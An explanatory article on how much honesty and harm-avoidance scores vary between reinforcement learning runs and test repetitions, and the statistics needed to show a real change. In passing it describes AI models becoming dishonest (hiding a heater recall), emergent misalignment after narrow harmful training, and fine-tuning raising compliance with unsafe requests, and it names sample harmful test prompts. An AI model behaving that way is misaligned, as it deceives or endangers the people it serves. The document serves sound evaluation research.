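# How much honesty and harm-avoidance scores vary between reinforcement learning runs, and what it takes to show a real change

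## What is measured, and where chance enters

A language model is a program that writes text one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. During post-training, developers adjust the weights further so that the model answers a question instead of continuing it. One way to do this is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of the computing power behind leading models.

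Reinforcement learning often rewards things like correct mathematics or working code. But the same weights also determine whether the model tells the truth and whether it helps someone who wants to hurt a neighbour, so training for one thing can change another. Researchers therefore test honesty and harm-avoidance before, during and after training and compare the scores. If a team trains the same model twice by the same method and changes only the random choices, the two results will usually score differently. To show that training made a model less honest, researchers have to rule out this chance variation as the explanation.

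### How reinforcement learning changes a model

Training starts from a model that can already answer questions. The training program picks a batch of prompts, say arithmetic problems, and has the model write several answers to each. The answers differ because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the program then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A reward function scores each answer. For arithmetic this can be a simple program that checks the result, but for conversation it is usually a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

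Then comes the weight update. Lambert writes its core as a product of two factors:

change in weights ∝ (how good the answer was) × (the direction that makes this answer more likely)

The update makes the answer more probable if the first factor is positive and less probable if it is negative. The changed model writes new answers, the reward function scores them, and the loop repeats. At intervals the program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and researchers test these checkpoints. A training run is one complete pass through the procedure, from a given starting model to the last checkpoint.

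Three training methods recur in the experiments on this subject, and only GRPO follows the loop just described.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers by adjusting its weights to predict them token by token. It uses no reward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, adjusting its weights to favour the better answer over the worse. It learns directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model.

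Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *OR Else* (2026) traces to the DeepSeekMath paper, has the model write a group of answers to one prompt and judges each answer against the others. The standard version rates an answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the rewards spread).

In GRPO, chance in sampling answers directly affects the weight updates. Suppose the model solves a problem one time in ten, and the program draws four answers. With probability 0.9⁴, about 66%, all four are wrong. Every reward then equals the average, so the problem contributes nothing to that round's update. If exactly one answer is right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets a normalized reward of +1.73, each wrong one gets −0.58, and the problem does contribute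 to the update. Two runs that start from identical weights and see identical prompts can therefore diverge in the first round, and in the next round they sample from models that already differ. Larger groups reduce this noise but don't eliminate it.

### From answers to a score

An ethical disposition score is the rate at which a model behaves honestly, or avoids harm, on a fixed set of test prompts. For example, an honesty prompt might cast the model as a shop assistant, tell it that the manufacturer has recalled a heater because of fires, and have a customer ask whether the heater is safe to leave on overnight. To answer honestly, the model has to mention the recall.

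Public test sets exist for harm-avoidance. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, checks for unsafe answers in 12 categories, such as hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. A prompt of this kind might ask for an anonymous letter to frighten a former partner into dropping a complaint, and a model that writes the letter fails.

A judge, usually a second language model with written instructions, labels each answer 1 for honest or harmless and 0 for dishonest or harmful. The score is the share of answers labeled 1. If the judge labels 450 of 500 answers honest, the score is 0.90.

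A test score can describe performance on the questions in the test or performance across the wider set of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, separates the two. When people talk about a model's honesty score, they nearly always mean the second.

### Where chance enters

A computer calculates its random choices from a starting number called the seed, and the training seed fixes the random choices of a training run. Many teams leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of added weights whose starting values are partly random. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry whose training was repeated under several seeds, reports that a new seed changed the adapter's starting values, the order of the training items, and dropout, the random switching-off of connections during training. The training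 items stayed the same.

That list comes from supervised training, where the example answers are fixed in advance. Reinforcement learning adds another source of chance, because the model trains on answers it samples during the run. An estimate of run-to-run variation under SFT may therefore be a poor guide to GRPO, and there is some reason to expect it to be too low.

The remaining sources of noise are in the test. Another 500 equally careful prompts would give a slightly different score, because some prompts are more likely than others to make a model lie. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that retesting on the same prompts can never reveal this kind of noise, so a researcher has to infer it from how much the results differ between prompts. Wang gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another 52. Even if each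 model gives the same answers every time, the gap means little, because the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 5.

The model's answers also vary at test time, for the same reason they vary in training. Fixing the seed does not remove all of the variation, because Lambert also lists batch size and the way the software splits a model across processors among the causes.

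The judge's scoring can also be inconsistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in its judges' scores to noise within a question rather than to differences between questions. Judges also differ in strictness, and adding prompts does not fix that, so Messing (2026) recommends averaging over several judges in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. When one judge scores both the earlier and the later checkpoint, its general strictness mostly cancels out. A judge that reacts to a side effect of the training is a worse problem. Lambert observes that training on human preferences tends to lengthen answers, and that two automatic ranking systems, AlpacaEval and WildBench, correct for length. A judge that favours long answers could give higher honesty scores when only the length has changed.

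### The variance of an average

Suppose a team trains R runs, tests the final checkpoint of each on the same K prompts, samples M answers per prompt, and averages all the labels into one score S. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a single model's score into a part from the choice of prompts and a part from the sampled answers. Messing extends the idea to prompt wording, temperature and judges, and divides each part by the number of things the design averages over. Neither formula contains a term for the training run, because both describe tests of finished models. Adding that term by the same rule gives:

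Var(S) = A/R + B/K + C/(R·K) + D/(R·K·M)

- A is the run-to-run variance: how much the true score, over all prompts the team might have used, differs between models trained identically except for the training seed.
- B is the variance between prompts: how much harder some prompts are than others for the typical run.
- C is the variance from mismatches between runs and prompts, as when one run does unusually badly on questions about recalled products.
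- D is the variance of a single label when the run and the prompt stay the same. It covers both the sampled answer and the wavering of the judge.

The formula leaves out any constant bias of the judge, which is an error of a different kind.

More prompts shrink the last three terms. More answers per prompt shrink only the last, with quickly diminishing returns. In an example of Miller's, where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second answer per question cuts the variance of the score by a third and four answers cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The term A/R contains neither K nor M, so only more training runs reduce it. More runs don't reduce B/K if every run uses the same prompts. If each run gets fresh prompts, B/K becomes B/(R·K).

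This example assumes a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.05, so A = 0.0025, and an honesty rate of 0.90 with one answer per prompt. A label that is 1 with probability 0.90 has variance 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, which is the sum of B, C and D. The standard error, the square root of Var(S), is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. The calculation below uses fresh prompts for each run.

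| Design | Labels in total | Variance from runs | Variance from prompts and answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 500 prompts | 500 | 0.002500 | 0.000180 | 0.052 |
| 1 run, 5,000 prompts | 5,000 | 0.002500 | 0.000018 | 0.050 |
| 5 runs, 500 prompts each | 2,500 | 0.000500 | 0.000036 | 0.023 |

Using ten times as many prompts barely reduces the standard error. Five runs of 500 prompts each more than halve it with half as many labels as the 5,000-prompt design, but they require four more training runs. If all five runs share the same 500 prompts, the standard error is between 0.023 and 0.026, depending on how much of the 0.09 within-run variance comes from differences between prompts.

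The example depends heavily on the assumed run-to-run standard deviation of 0.05. If it is 0.005 instead, the conclusion reverses. One run with 500 prompts then has a standard error of 0.014, and using 5,000 prompts reduces it to about 0.007. Deciding whether to spend money on prompts or on runs therefore requires measuring A.

Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, proved that the variance of several runs' scores on one test overestimates, on average, the true variance between runs. Two equally good models fail on different items, so they get different scores on a finite test. Jordan's correction subtracts the variance that such unrelated errors would produce. For a standard image classifier, it reduced the standard deviation between runs from about 0.15 to 0.03 percentage points. In the honesty example, the excess variance is at most 0.09/500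 = 0.00018, which is small compared with the variance of 0.0025. But if the true standard deviation were 0.01, the team could observe 0.017 and conclude that its training was much less stable than it is.

### Two questions about the same scores

Suppose a model scores 0.90 before training and 0.84 after it, on 500 prompts each time. One question is whether these two checkpoints differ. Their weights are fixed, so the training seed no longer matters, and the only noise comes from the prompts, the sampled answers and the judge. In the example above, that noise gives a single checkpoint a standard error of 0.013 on 500 prompts and 0.004 on 5,000. A company about to release the second checkpoint needs this answer and can get it with more testing.

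A researcher can also ask whether this training method changes honesty. The answer must also apply to runs nobody has carried out yet, so the standard error has to include run-to-run variation, and for one run it stays near 0.05 however long the test is. A fall of 0.06 could therefore be well established for one checkpoint but only weak evidence that the method changes honesty.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish a particular pretrained model, which they call the artifact, from the procedure that produced it. They define a procedure's performance as the average over all the seeds it might have had. To let others study the procedure, they trained BERT, a widely used language model of the time, 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. The same distinction applies to honesty. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean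 27B Language Model* (2026), re-testing one checkpoint changed its rate of stereotyped answers by 0.013 percentage points, while the estimated effect of training differed by 0.676 points between three seeds.

The unit of replication is what an experimenter must repeat independently. For a claim about a training method, that unit is the training run. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) adopts this rule explicitly, treating the checkpoints of one run as repeated measurements of that run. Twenty checkpoints from a single run therefore still count as one run. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) show in *MaP* that scores also rise and fall between neighbouring checkpoints during pretraining.

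Developers have a good practical reason to care mostly about the checkpoint. Lambert advises training teams to run several seeds on their best settings, since a team can release a lucky outlier. But a paper that reports only the best run will tend to overstate the method's effect.

Even with unlimited data, we can get different answers when we ask whether a final checkpoint differs in honesty from the starting model and whether the training method changes honesty on average. Selection, where the reward favours less honest answers, and decay, where other learning overwrites honesty, both push the average over runs in one direction. Under random drift, honesty rises in some runs and falls in others, so every final checkpoint really differs from the starting model, but the method has no average effect on honesty.

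## Testing one unchanged model many times

Evaluation noise is the variation in a score when researchers test the same weights repeatedly. A team can measure it on a single checkpoint by generating extra answers, without any more training. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured it for harm-avoidance by repeatedly giving four models the same harmful requests.

### How often a refusal changes

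Larsen tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, all small by current standards. The 876 requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of requests a model should refuse. Larsen left out the text that attackers append to get past a refusal. Each model answered each request 20 times, once for each combination of five random seeds and four temperatures.

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 1, the program draws tokens with the probabilities the model assigns them. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the likelier tokens, and at 0 the program always picks the most likely one. The seeds in this experiment affect only these draws and are separate from the training seed.

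A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Larsen counts a prompt as flipped if its answers did not all get the same label. That is a loose criterion: a change from a flat refusal to a hedged half-answer counts, and so does a single odd answer out of 20. Between 18% and 28% of prompts flipped over all 20 answers, depending on the model. That range mixes chance with the effect of changing the temperature, so the share of prompts that flipped at one fixed temperature, with only the seed varying, is more useful:

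| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Many of the flips involve the middle label, partial answers. Averaged over the models, 24.9% of prompts flipped across the 20 answers. Counting partial answers as compliance lowered that to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals lowered it to 11.4%.

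The flips are also more common in some kinds of request. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. Of the 112 requests involving copyright, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A test with many borderline requests will therefore be noisier than one of the same size with clear-cut ones.

Flip rates are easy to misread because they rise with the number of answers. If an unchanged model complies with a request 5% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one flip is 23% in five answers and 64% in twenty.

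A high flip rate also doesn't imply an unstable score. At temperature 1, Llama flipped on 23.6% of prompts, about 207 of 876. Even if all 207 were coin tosses between refusing and complying, which is a pessimistic assumption, the number of refusals would have a standard deviation of about 7, or 0.8 percentage points on the score. Larsen warns that evaluators with different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. The warning is right for a single prompt, since one answer from Llama at temperature 1 matched the majority of five only 90.3% of the time. But it is too strong for the average over 876 prompts, because errors in the two directions mostly cancel. On a test of 50 prompts with the same share of coin tosses, the standard deviation would be 3.4 points, and the warning would matter more. Rankings are less stable than scores, since neighbouring models can be very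 close. *ReasonBENCH*, a set of repeated reasoning tests, found that variation between runs was often large enough to reorder models.

### Why temperature 0 still varies

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it always takes the most likely token. Larsen compared the texts and found that Llama gave five identical answers on 73.4% of prompts, while Qwen 2.5 did so on only 17.6%.

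The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the common explanation that a graphics processor runs many additions in parallel and so may add the numbers in a different order each time.

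Thinking Machines Lab considers that explanation incomplete. Its engineers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. They attribute the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the software splits up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are. That number changes with server load, so the same prompt can get slightly different rounding at different times. This usually has no visible effect, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word.

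Larsen blames rounding in batched processing but did not test which mechanism was at work. A fixed seed would not help in either case because it controls only the random draws, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Engineers can make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch, but this slows it down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for the original version by Thinking Machines Lab.

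Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model normally lies 45% of the time on a yes-or-no question. At temperature 0 on a perfectly repeatable server, it would always tell the truth on that question, and if training raised the rate to 55%, it would always lie. The test would exaggerate that small change but miss a rise from 5% to 45%. In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, temperature 0 triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and resampling can't reduce it. When the answer is a single token, it is better to read the model's probability for that token, which removes the sampling noise and preserves the underlying rate.

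### Noise from the judge

Some of the flips at temperature 0 come from the judge. Larsen looked at the prompts where all five answers were identical, so any difference in the labels had to come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. The judge alone therefore produced at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0.

The true number is probably higher, because the judge can also be inconsistent on answers that differ by a word or two. If the rate of 9 in 154 held across all 876 prompts, the judge would be inconsistent on about 51 of them, but nobody has checked whether it does. Larsen ran the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, which likely added to the noise. Larsen could not run the check for Qwen 3 or Gemma.

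Asking the same judge to rate an answer several times helps less than it seems. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times each. The ten ratings agreed so closely that they carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Repetition reduces random variation in the ratings, but a judge that has misread an answer will mostly misread it again.

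Changing the judge can affect scores more than one judge's inconsistency does. Larsen also had Llama 3.1 70B label the answers of two of the models. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the 35,005 answers, but Llama 70B labelled 5.6% of all the answers as compliance and Claude labelled 8.3%. A team that changed judges between two checkpoints could mistake that 2.7-percentage-point gap for an effect of training.

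### Eight answers to one prompt are not eight independent answers

Suppose a model gives harmful advice nearly every time on one prompt and almost never on another. Seven more answers to each prompt add little information beyond the first, so counting all eight as independent evidence makes the score look more precise than it is.

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let each label have variance σ², and let any two answers to the same prompt have correlation ρ. The sum of m answers has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², because there are m(m − 1) ordered pairs of answers and each adds ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

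σ²/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in brackets is the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965 for surveys that interview people in groups. The correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. For a single model, using the terms from the earlier formula for the variance of an average, ρ = (B + C)/(B + C + D). If ρ is 0, the answers are independent and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, every answer to a prompt gets the same label, so m answers give no more information than one.

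Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained a small model on harmful medical advice, then asked it 168 questions on other subjects, eight times each. Their judge found 360 of the 1,344 answers (26.8%) misaligned. They gave no standard error for this rate.

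If the 1,344 answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.268 × 0.732/1,344), or about 0.012. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5 and the standard error would be √4.5 times larger, about 0.026. The value 0.5 is an assumption, because ρ cannot be calculated from the published rate.

Other tests give some idea of what is realistic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, measured a correlation of 0.171, so its 8,830 answers were worth about 1,716 independent ones. Its answers to each prompt came from eight model variants under three conditions, which may have lowered the correlation. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people models mention by name, measured 0.258 and found 2,400 answers worth 407. Applied to the medical model, these values give:

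| ρ | Source of the value | Independent answers that 1,344 are worth | Standard error | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Treating all answers as independent | 1,344 | 0.012 | 24.4% to 29.2% |
| 0.171 | Measured in *The Granularity Gap* | 612 | 0.018 | 23.3% to 30.3% |
| 0.258 | Measured in *Who Gets Named* | 479 | 0.020 | 22.8% to 30.8% |
| 0.5 | Assumed | 299 | 0.026 | 21.8% to 31.8% |
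| 1 | Upper limit | 168 | 0.034 | 20.1% to 33.5% |

A team that has the individual labels doesn't need to guess ρ. It can average the eight labels for each prompt, treat the 168 averages as the data, and divide their standard deviation by √168 to get the standard error. Haseeb and Tahir used a similar method in a later experiment on nine prompts, computing their intervals by resampling whole prompts and keeping all the answers to each.

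Miller brought this correction to language-model testing in 2024, borrowing clustered standard errors from the social sciences. These sum the products of the errors within each group, so ρ doesn't have to be estimated separately. Miller applied the method to Anthropic models on three tests whose questions come in groups. The standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in many languages. It barely changed on RACE-H, another reading test. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies the same idea by resampling whole groups.

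The correction above applies to one model's score. When two models answer the same prompts, a paired test is better because the difficulty of each prompt largely cancels out. *Who Gets Named* warns that applying the design effect to such a comparison would push the standard error in the wrong direction.

### When there are few prompts

K prompts give no more information than K/ρ independent answers, however many answers a team samples. With ρ at 0.258, the limit for eight prompts is about 31 independent answers. Evaluations in this field often use eight prompts because there are eight standard questions for emergent misalignment.

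Clustered standard errors also become unreliable with few prompts. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum and reports that with 11 to 20, tests meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had a related problem with 20 prompts and 84 answers to each. A standard test of one effect on harmful answers gave p = 0.025, meaning that a result at least this strong would arise by chance 2.5% of the time if there were no effect. Resampling whole prompts raised p to 0.18. The study kept 0.025 as its main figure because harmful answers were so rare that some resamples contained hardly any, which disrupted the calculation. That reason may be valid, but the result remains uncertain because it depends so much on the choice of test.

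Reports of rare failures also need to state whether a rate counts prompts or answers. For Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported four harmful cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts would produce a harmful case. But users receive answers, and calculating the share of harmful answers requires knowing how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, which Anthropic did not publish.

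An appendix to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) lists how many independent units each set of measurements contains. One set of 5,200 judged answers came from 8 questions. Another had 195 rows but only 75 distinct prompts, because each prompt appeared with two or three alternative good answers.

Nadaf used the 195 rows to test whether an edit to the model's weights reduced misalignment more than it reduced the model's ability to write a villain, and found that it did not. To show that any such effect was negligibly small, he required the whole 95% interval to lie within 0.4 standard deviations of zero. Counted by rows, the interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139 and met this requirement. Counted by prompts, the interval was wider and its lower end fell below −0.4. The estimate still had the same sign, but Nadaf could no longer rule out an effect of meaningful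 size.

In Nadaf's case, false precision made a failure to find an effect look like proof that there was none. A company that reports no loss of honesty after training can make the same mistake if it uses the number of answers, not the number of prompts, as its sample size. False precision can also make noise look like a finding, which is the more common worry.

### Where the judge draws the line

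Many judges rate answers from 0 to 100, and researchers choose a cut-off. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) tested how much the cut-off matters. They trained four small models on advice that is good in its own setting, such as keeping research data, then asked them about settings where the same advice is bad, such as keeping the private data of an app's users. They counted an answer as misaligned if the judge scored it 70 or more for misalignment.

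By that standard, misalignment on questions about privacy rose from 0.2–2.4% before training to 11.9–31.2% after it. Bakman and colleagues repeated the scoring with cut-offs from 50 to 90. The rates changed, but the before-and-after pattern held for all the models and subjects. This is good evidence for changes as large as theirs, but weaker evidence for a change of a few percentage points, where a small shift in the judge's scores could affect the rate as much as the training.

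Nadaf used a judge that scored answers for alignment, and counted any score below 30 as misaligned. Across 2,100 answers from one model, the judge gave only ten different scores, all multiples of five. More than four-fifths of the answers scored either 20, which counted as misaligned, or 30, which did not. Raising the cut-off from 30 to 31 would have reclassified every answer that scored 30. When scores are bunched like this, a team should report the average raw score or the rates at several cut-offs alongside the headline rate.

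Researchers also need a cut-off for coherence, because a judge may score gibberish as misaligned. Nadaf required a coherence score of at least 50, and Haseeb and Tahir required 70, so their misalignment rates are not directly comparable. The cut-off can also hide misalignment, because every incoherent answer counts as not misaligned. In one of Nadaf's experiments, stronger interference with the model's internal activity made it more misaligned, until it stopped writing sensibly. The share of coherent answers then fell from 98% to 5%, and the measured misalignment rate dropped from 45% to about 5%, although 87% of the remaining coherent answers were misaligned. Larsen suspects a similar effect in the refusal tests, where compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1. The models may have been too incoherent to help with harmful requests, so their low compliance does not necessarily mean they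 were safer.

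## Same training data, different random seeds

Measuring variance between runs requires training the same model more than once. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Only the order of the examples and the starting values of a small output layer changed between runs.

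The 100 models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new questions of the kind they had trained on, and two models picked at random agreed on 93.1% of the answers. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of questions on which certain shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. But "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor.

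| Questions | False inference the model should reject | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained task | (various) | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | under 0.5 |
| Subject and object swapped | "The doctor visited the lawyer", so the lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Extra phrase after the subject | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", so the doctors saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
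| Passive sentences | "The senators were helped by the managers", so the senators helped the managers | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

BERT picks the likeliest of three labels without random sampling, so these gaps come from differences in what the models learned. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 models, which found that the ones using grammar and the ones matching words lie in separate basins, regions of possible weights where the training error is low, with higher error around them. Both kinds of model had solved the training task about equally well, and their scores on that task didn't show which kind a run had produced.

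McCoy and colleagues guessed that the models would vary even more if each run also repeated BERT's pretraining. Later work on families of BERT models, summarised in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), found that changing the pretraining seed adds less disagreement on task predictions than changing the fine-tuning seed.

### What the training objective leaves open

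In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on the trained task. They compare such a procedure to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions.

Even a model with two weights can fit the same training data perfectly from different random starts and then give different outputs on new inputs. Suppose it receives two signals, a and b, and outputs w₁a + w₂b. In the training data, a and b are always equal and the correct output is their shared value, so any weights that add up to 1 give zero error. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference w₁ − w₂ stays at its starting value. A run that starts at (0.6, 0) ends at (0.8, 0.2), and a run that starts at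 (0, 0.6) ends at (0.2, 0.8). On a test where a is 1 and b is 0, the first outputs 0.8 and the second 0.2.

Honesty can differ in the same way. A reward for correct arithmetic gives the same score to a model that would tell a customer about a heater recall and one that would hide it. If a run drifts towards hiding the recall by chance, the reward won't correct it.

But an unconstrained trait varies between runs only if something random also affects it. If both runs in the example start from the same weights, they end at the same weights whatever the order of the data, because training never changes the difference. Post-training runs normally start from the same model, so any variation has to come from the choices that the training seed fixes. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly those choices affect honesty.

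D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the behaviour people want. If the data favour a bad habit, identically trained models should all pick it up. If the data only fail to rule it out, some models will have it and others won't. The BERT results show both patterns. All 100 models failed on passive sentences, while scores on swapped subjects ran from 0% to 66%. If a reward selects against honesty, the results should be more like those for passive sentences, with most runs moving the same way.

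D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records. They kept the training procedure fixed except for details such as the seed, then compared the resulting models on tests that differed from the training task. Jordan found that correcting for the finite size of the test set removed most of the apparent variance in a standard image classifier, but notes that the variance is real when the test data differ from the training data. Giving an honesty test to a model trained on arithmetic is a large shift of this kind.

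Jordan's second exception is unstable training. He trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. After the correction, the standard deviation between runs was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, a hundredfold difference in variance. The run-to-run variance of one model may therefore be a poor estimate of another's, even within the same family.

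Newer language models also vary more between seeds on some side traits than on general ability. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) trained models on the same instruction data with three seeds and tested them for cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement that psychologists study in people. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied somewhat less.

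### Five seeds and 440 unsafe requests

Ordinary training data often do not determine how much a model avoids harm. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much harm-avoidance varies between runs. They trained adapters by SFT for two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. Earlier researchers had removed anything related to safety from both datasets, and each supplied 14,624 examples. Training lasted five epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data), with a checkpoint saved after each, and the team repeated every run with five training seeds.

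The checkpoints were tested on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories. The harmfulness score is the share of requests the model helps with, so a higher score is worse. The judge was a small model that SORRY-Bench's developers had trained on 2,640 human-labelled answers. Its agreement with people was 81% on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

Fraser and colleagues first measured evaluation noise by testing individual checkpoints five times each at temperature 0.7. Scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals, so a researcher's conclusion could depend on whether a model "got 'lucky' or 'unlucky'". They then compared the five seeds.

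Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in all four combinations of model and data, whatever the seed, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another after four epochs on Dolly.

Part of that gap comes from random variation in the sampled answers. If all five models were equally harmful, with a true rate of 0.775, halfway between the two scores, then with one sampled answer to each of 440 requests, the standard deviation of each score would be at most √(0.775 × 0.225/440), or 0.020. This is an upper limit because all five models answered the same requests, and some requests get nearly the same response every time. The gap between the highest and lowest of five normally distributed scores averages 2.33 standard deviations. Sampling alone would produce an average gap of at most about 0.046, roughly half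 of Fraser and colleagues' 0.09.

That much sampling noise would produce a gap of 0.09 only about 1.2% of the time. But Fraser and colleagues picked this case because it was the worst, and there were 20 to pick from at this temperature (two models, two datasets, five epochs). The chance that at least one of the 20 would show such a gap is about 21%. That calculation uses the upper limit for the noise. If half of the variance in the labels came from differences between requests, the chance would be about 0.1%.

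The training seed probably affected the scores here, but by less than the 0.09 gap suggests. A gap of 0.09 between the highest and lowest of five scores corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.039. Removing the largest possible contribution from sampling leaves 0.033 for variation between training runs. That is the worst case, and the typical figure is likely to be lower. Both are below the 0.05 assumed in the earlier example of one run against five.

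Scoring at temperature 0 avoids most of this problem. Fraser and colleagues attribute all the variation in these scores to the training seed, which is nearly right, but rounding on the server can still change a few answers.

### What a single run could have got wrong

Fraser and colleagues also found that, averaged over the five seeds, the Llama models were always more harmful at temperature 0.7 than at 0. They warn that anyone who had trained only one Llama model might have concluded otherwise, because the ranges of scores at the two temperatures overlap considerably. Temperature made no visible difference for Mistral.

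The warning is reasonable, but overlapping ranges don't prove it. For example, one run might score 0.75 at temperature 0 and 0.78 at 0.7, while another scores 0.79 and 0.82. The ranges for the two temperatures overlap, yet harmfulness rises by 0.03 in both runs. A researcher who tested either model at both temperatures would get the direction right, because differences in overall harmfulness between runs don't affect a comparison within one run.

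A single run could still mislead in several ways. Someone might compare one run at temperature 0 with a different run at 0.7. The effect of temperature might differ between runs. The test might also be too noisy. If the true rise were 0.02 and the score at 0.7 had a standard deviation of 0.02, one test would show a fall about 16% of the time. To find out which of these applies, researchers need the change in score within each run.

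Earlier experiments, usually with one run per setting, gave conflicting results on whether more epochs make a model more harmful. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed level with further training in all four combinations. They also repeated the training with the human-written answers replaced by Llama's own answers to the same questions. The resulting models were far less harmful, again over five seeds. This suggests that unfamiliar content causes most of the harmfulness. Differences of that size are easy to see with five runs.

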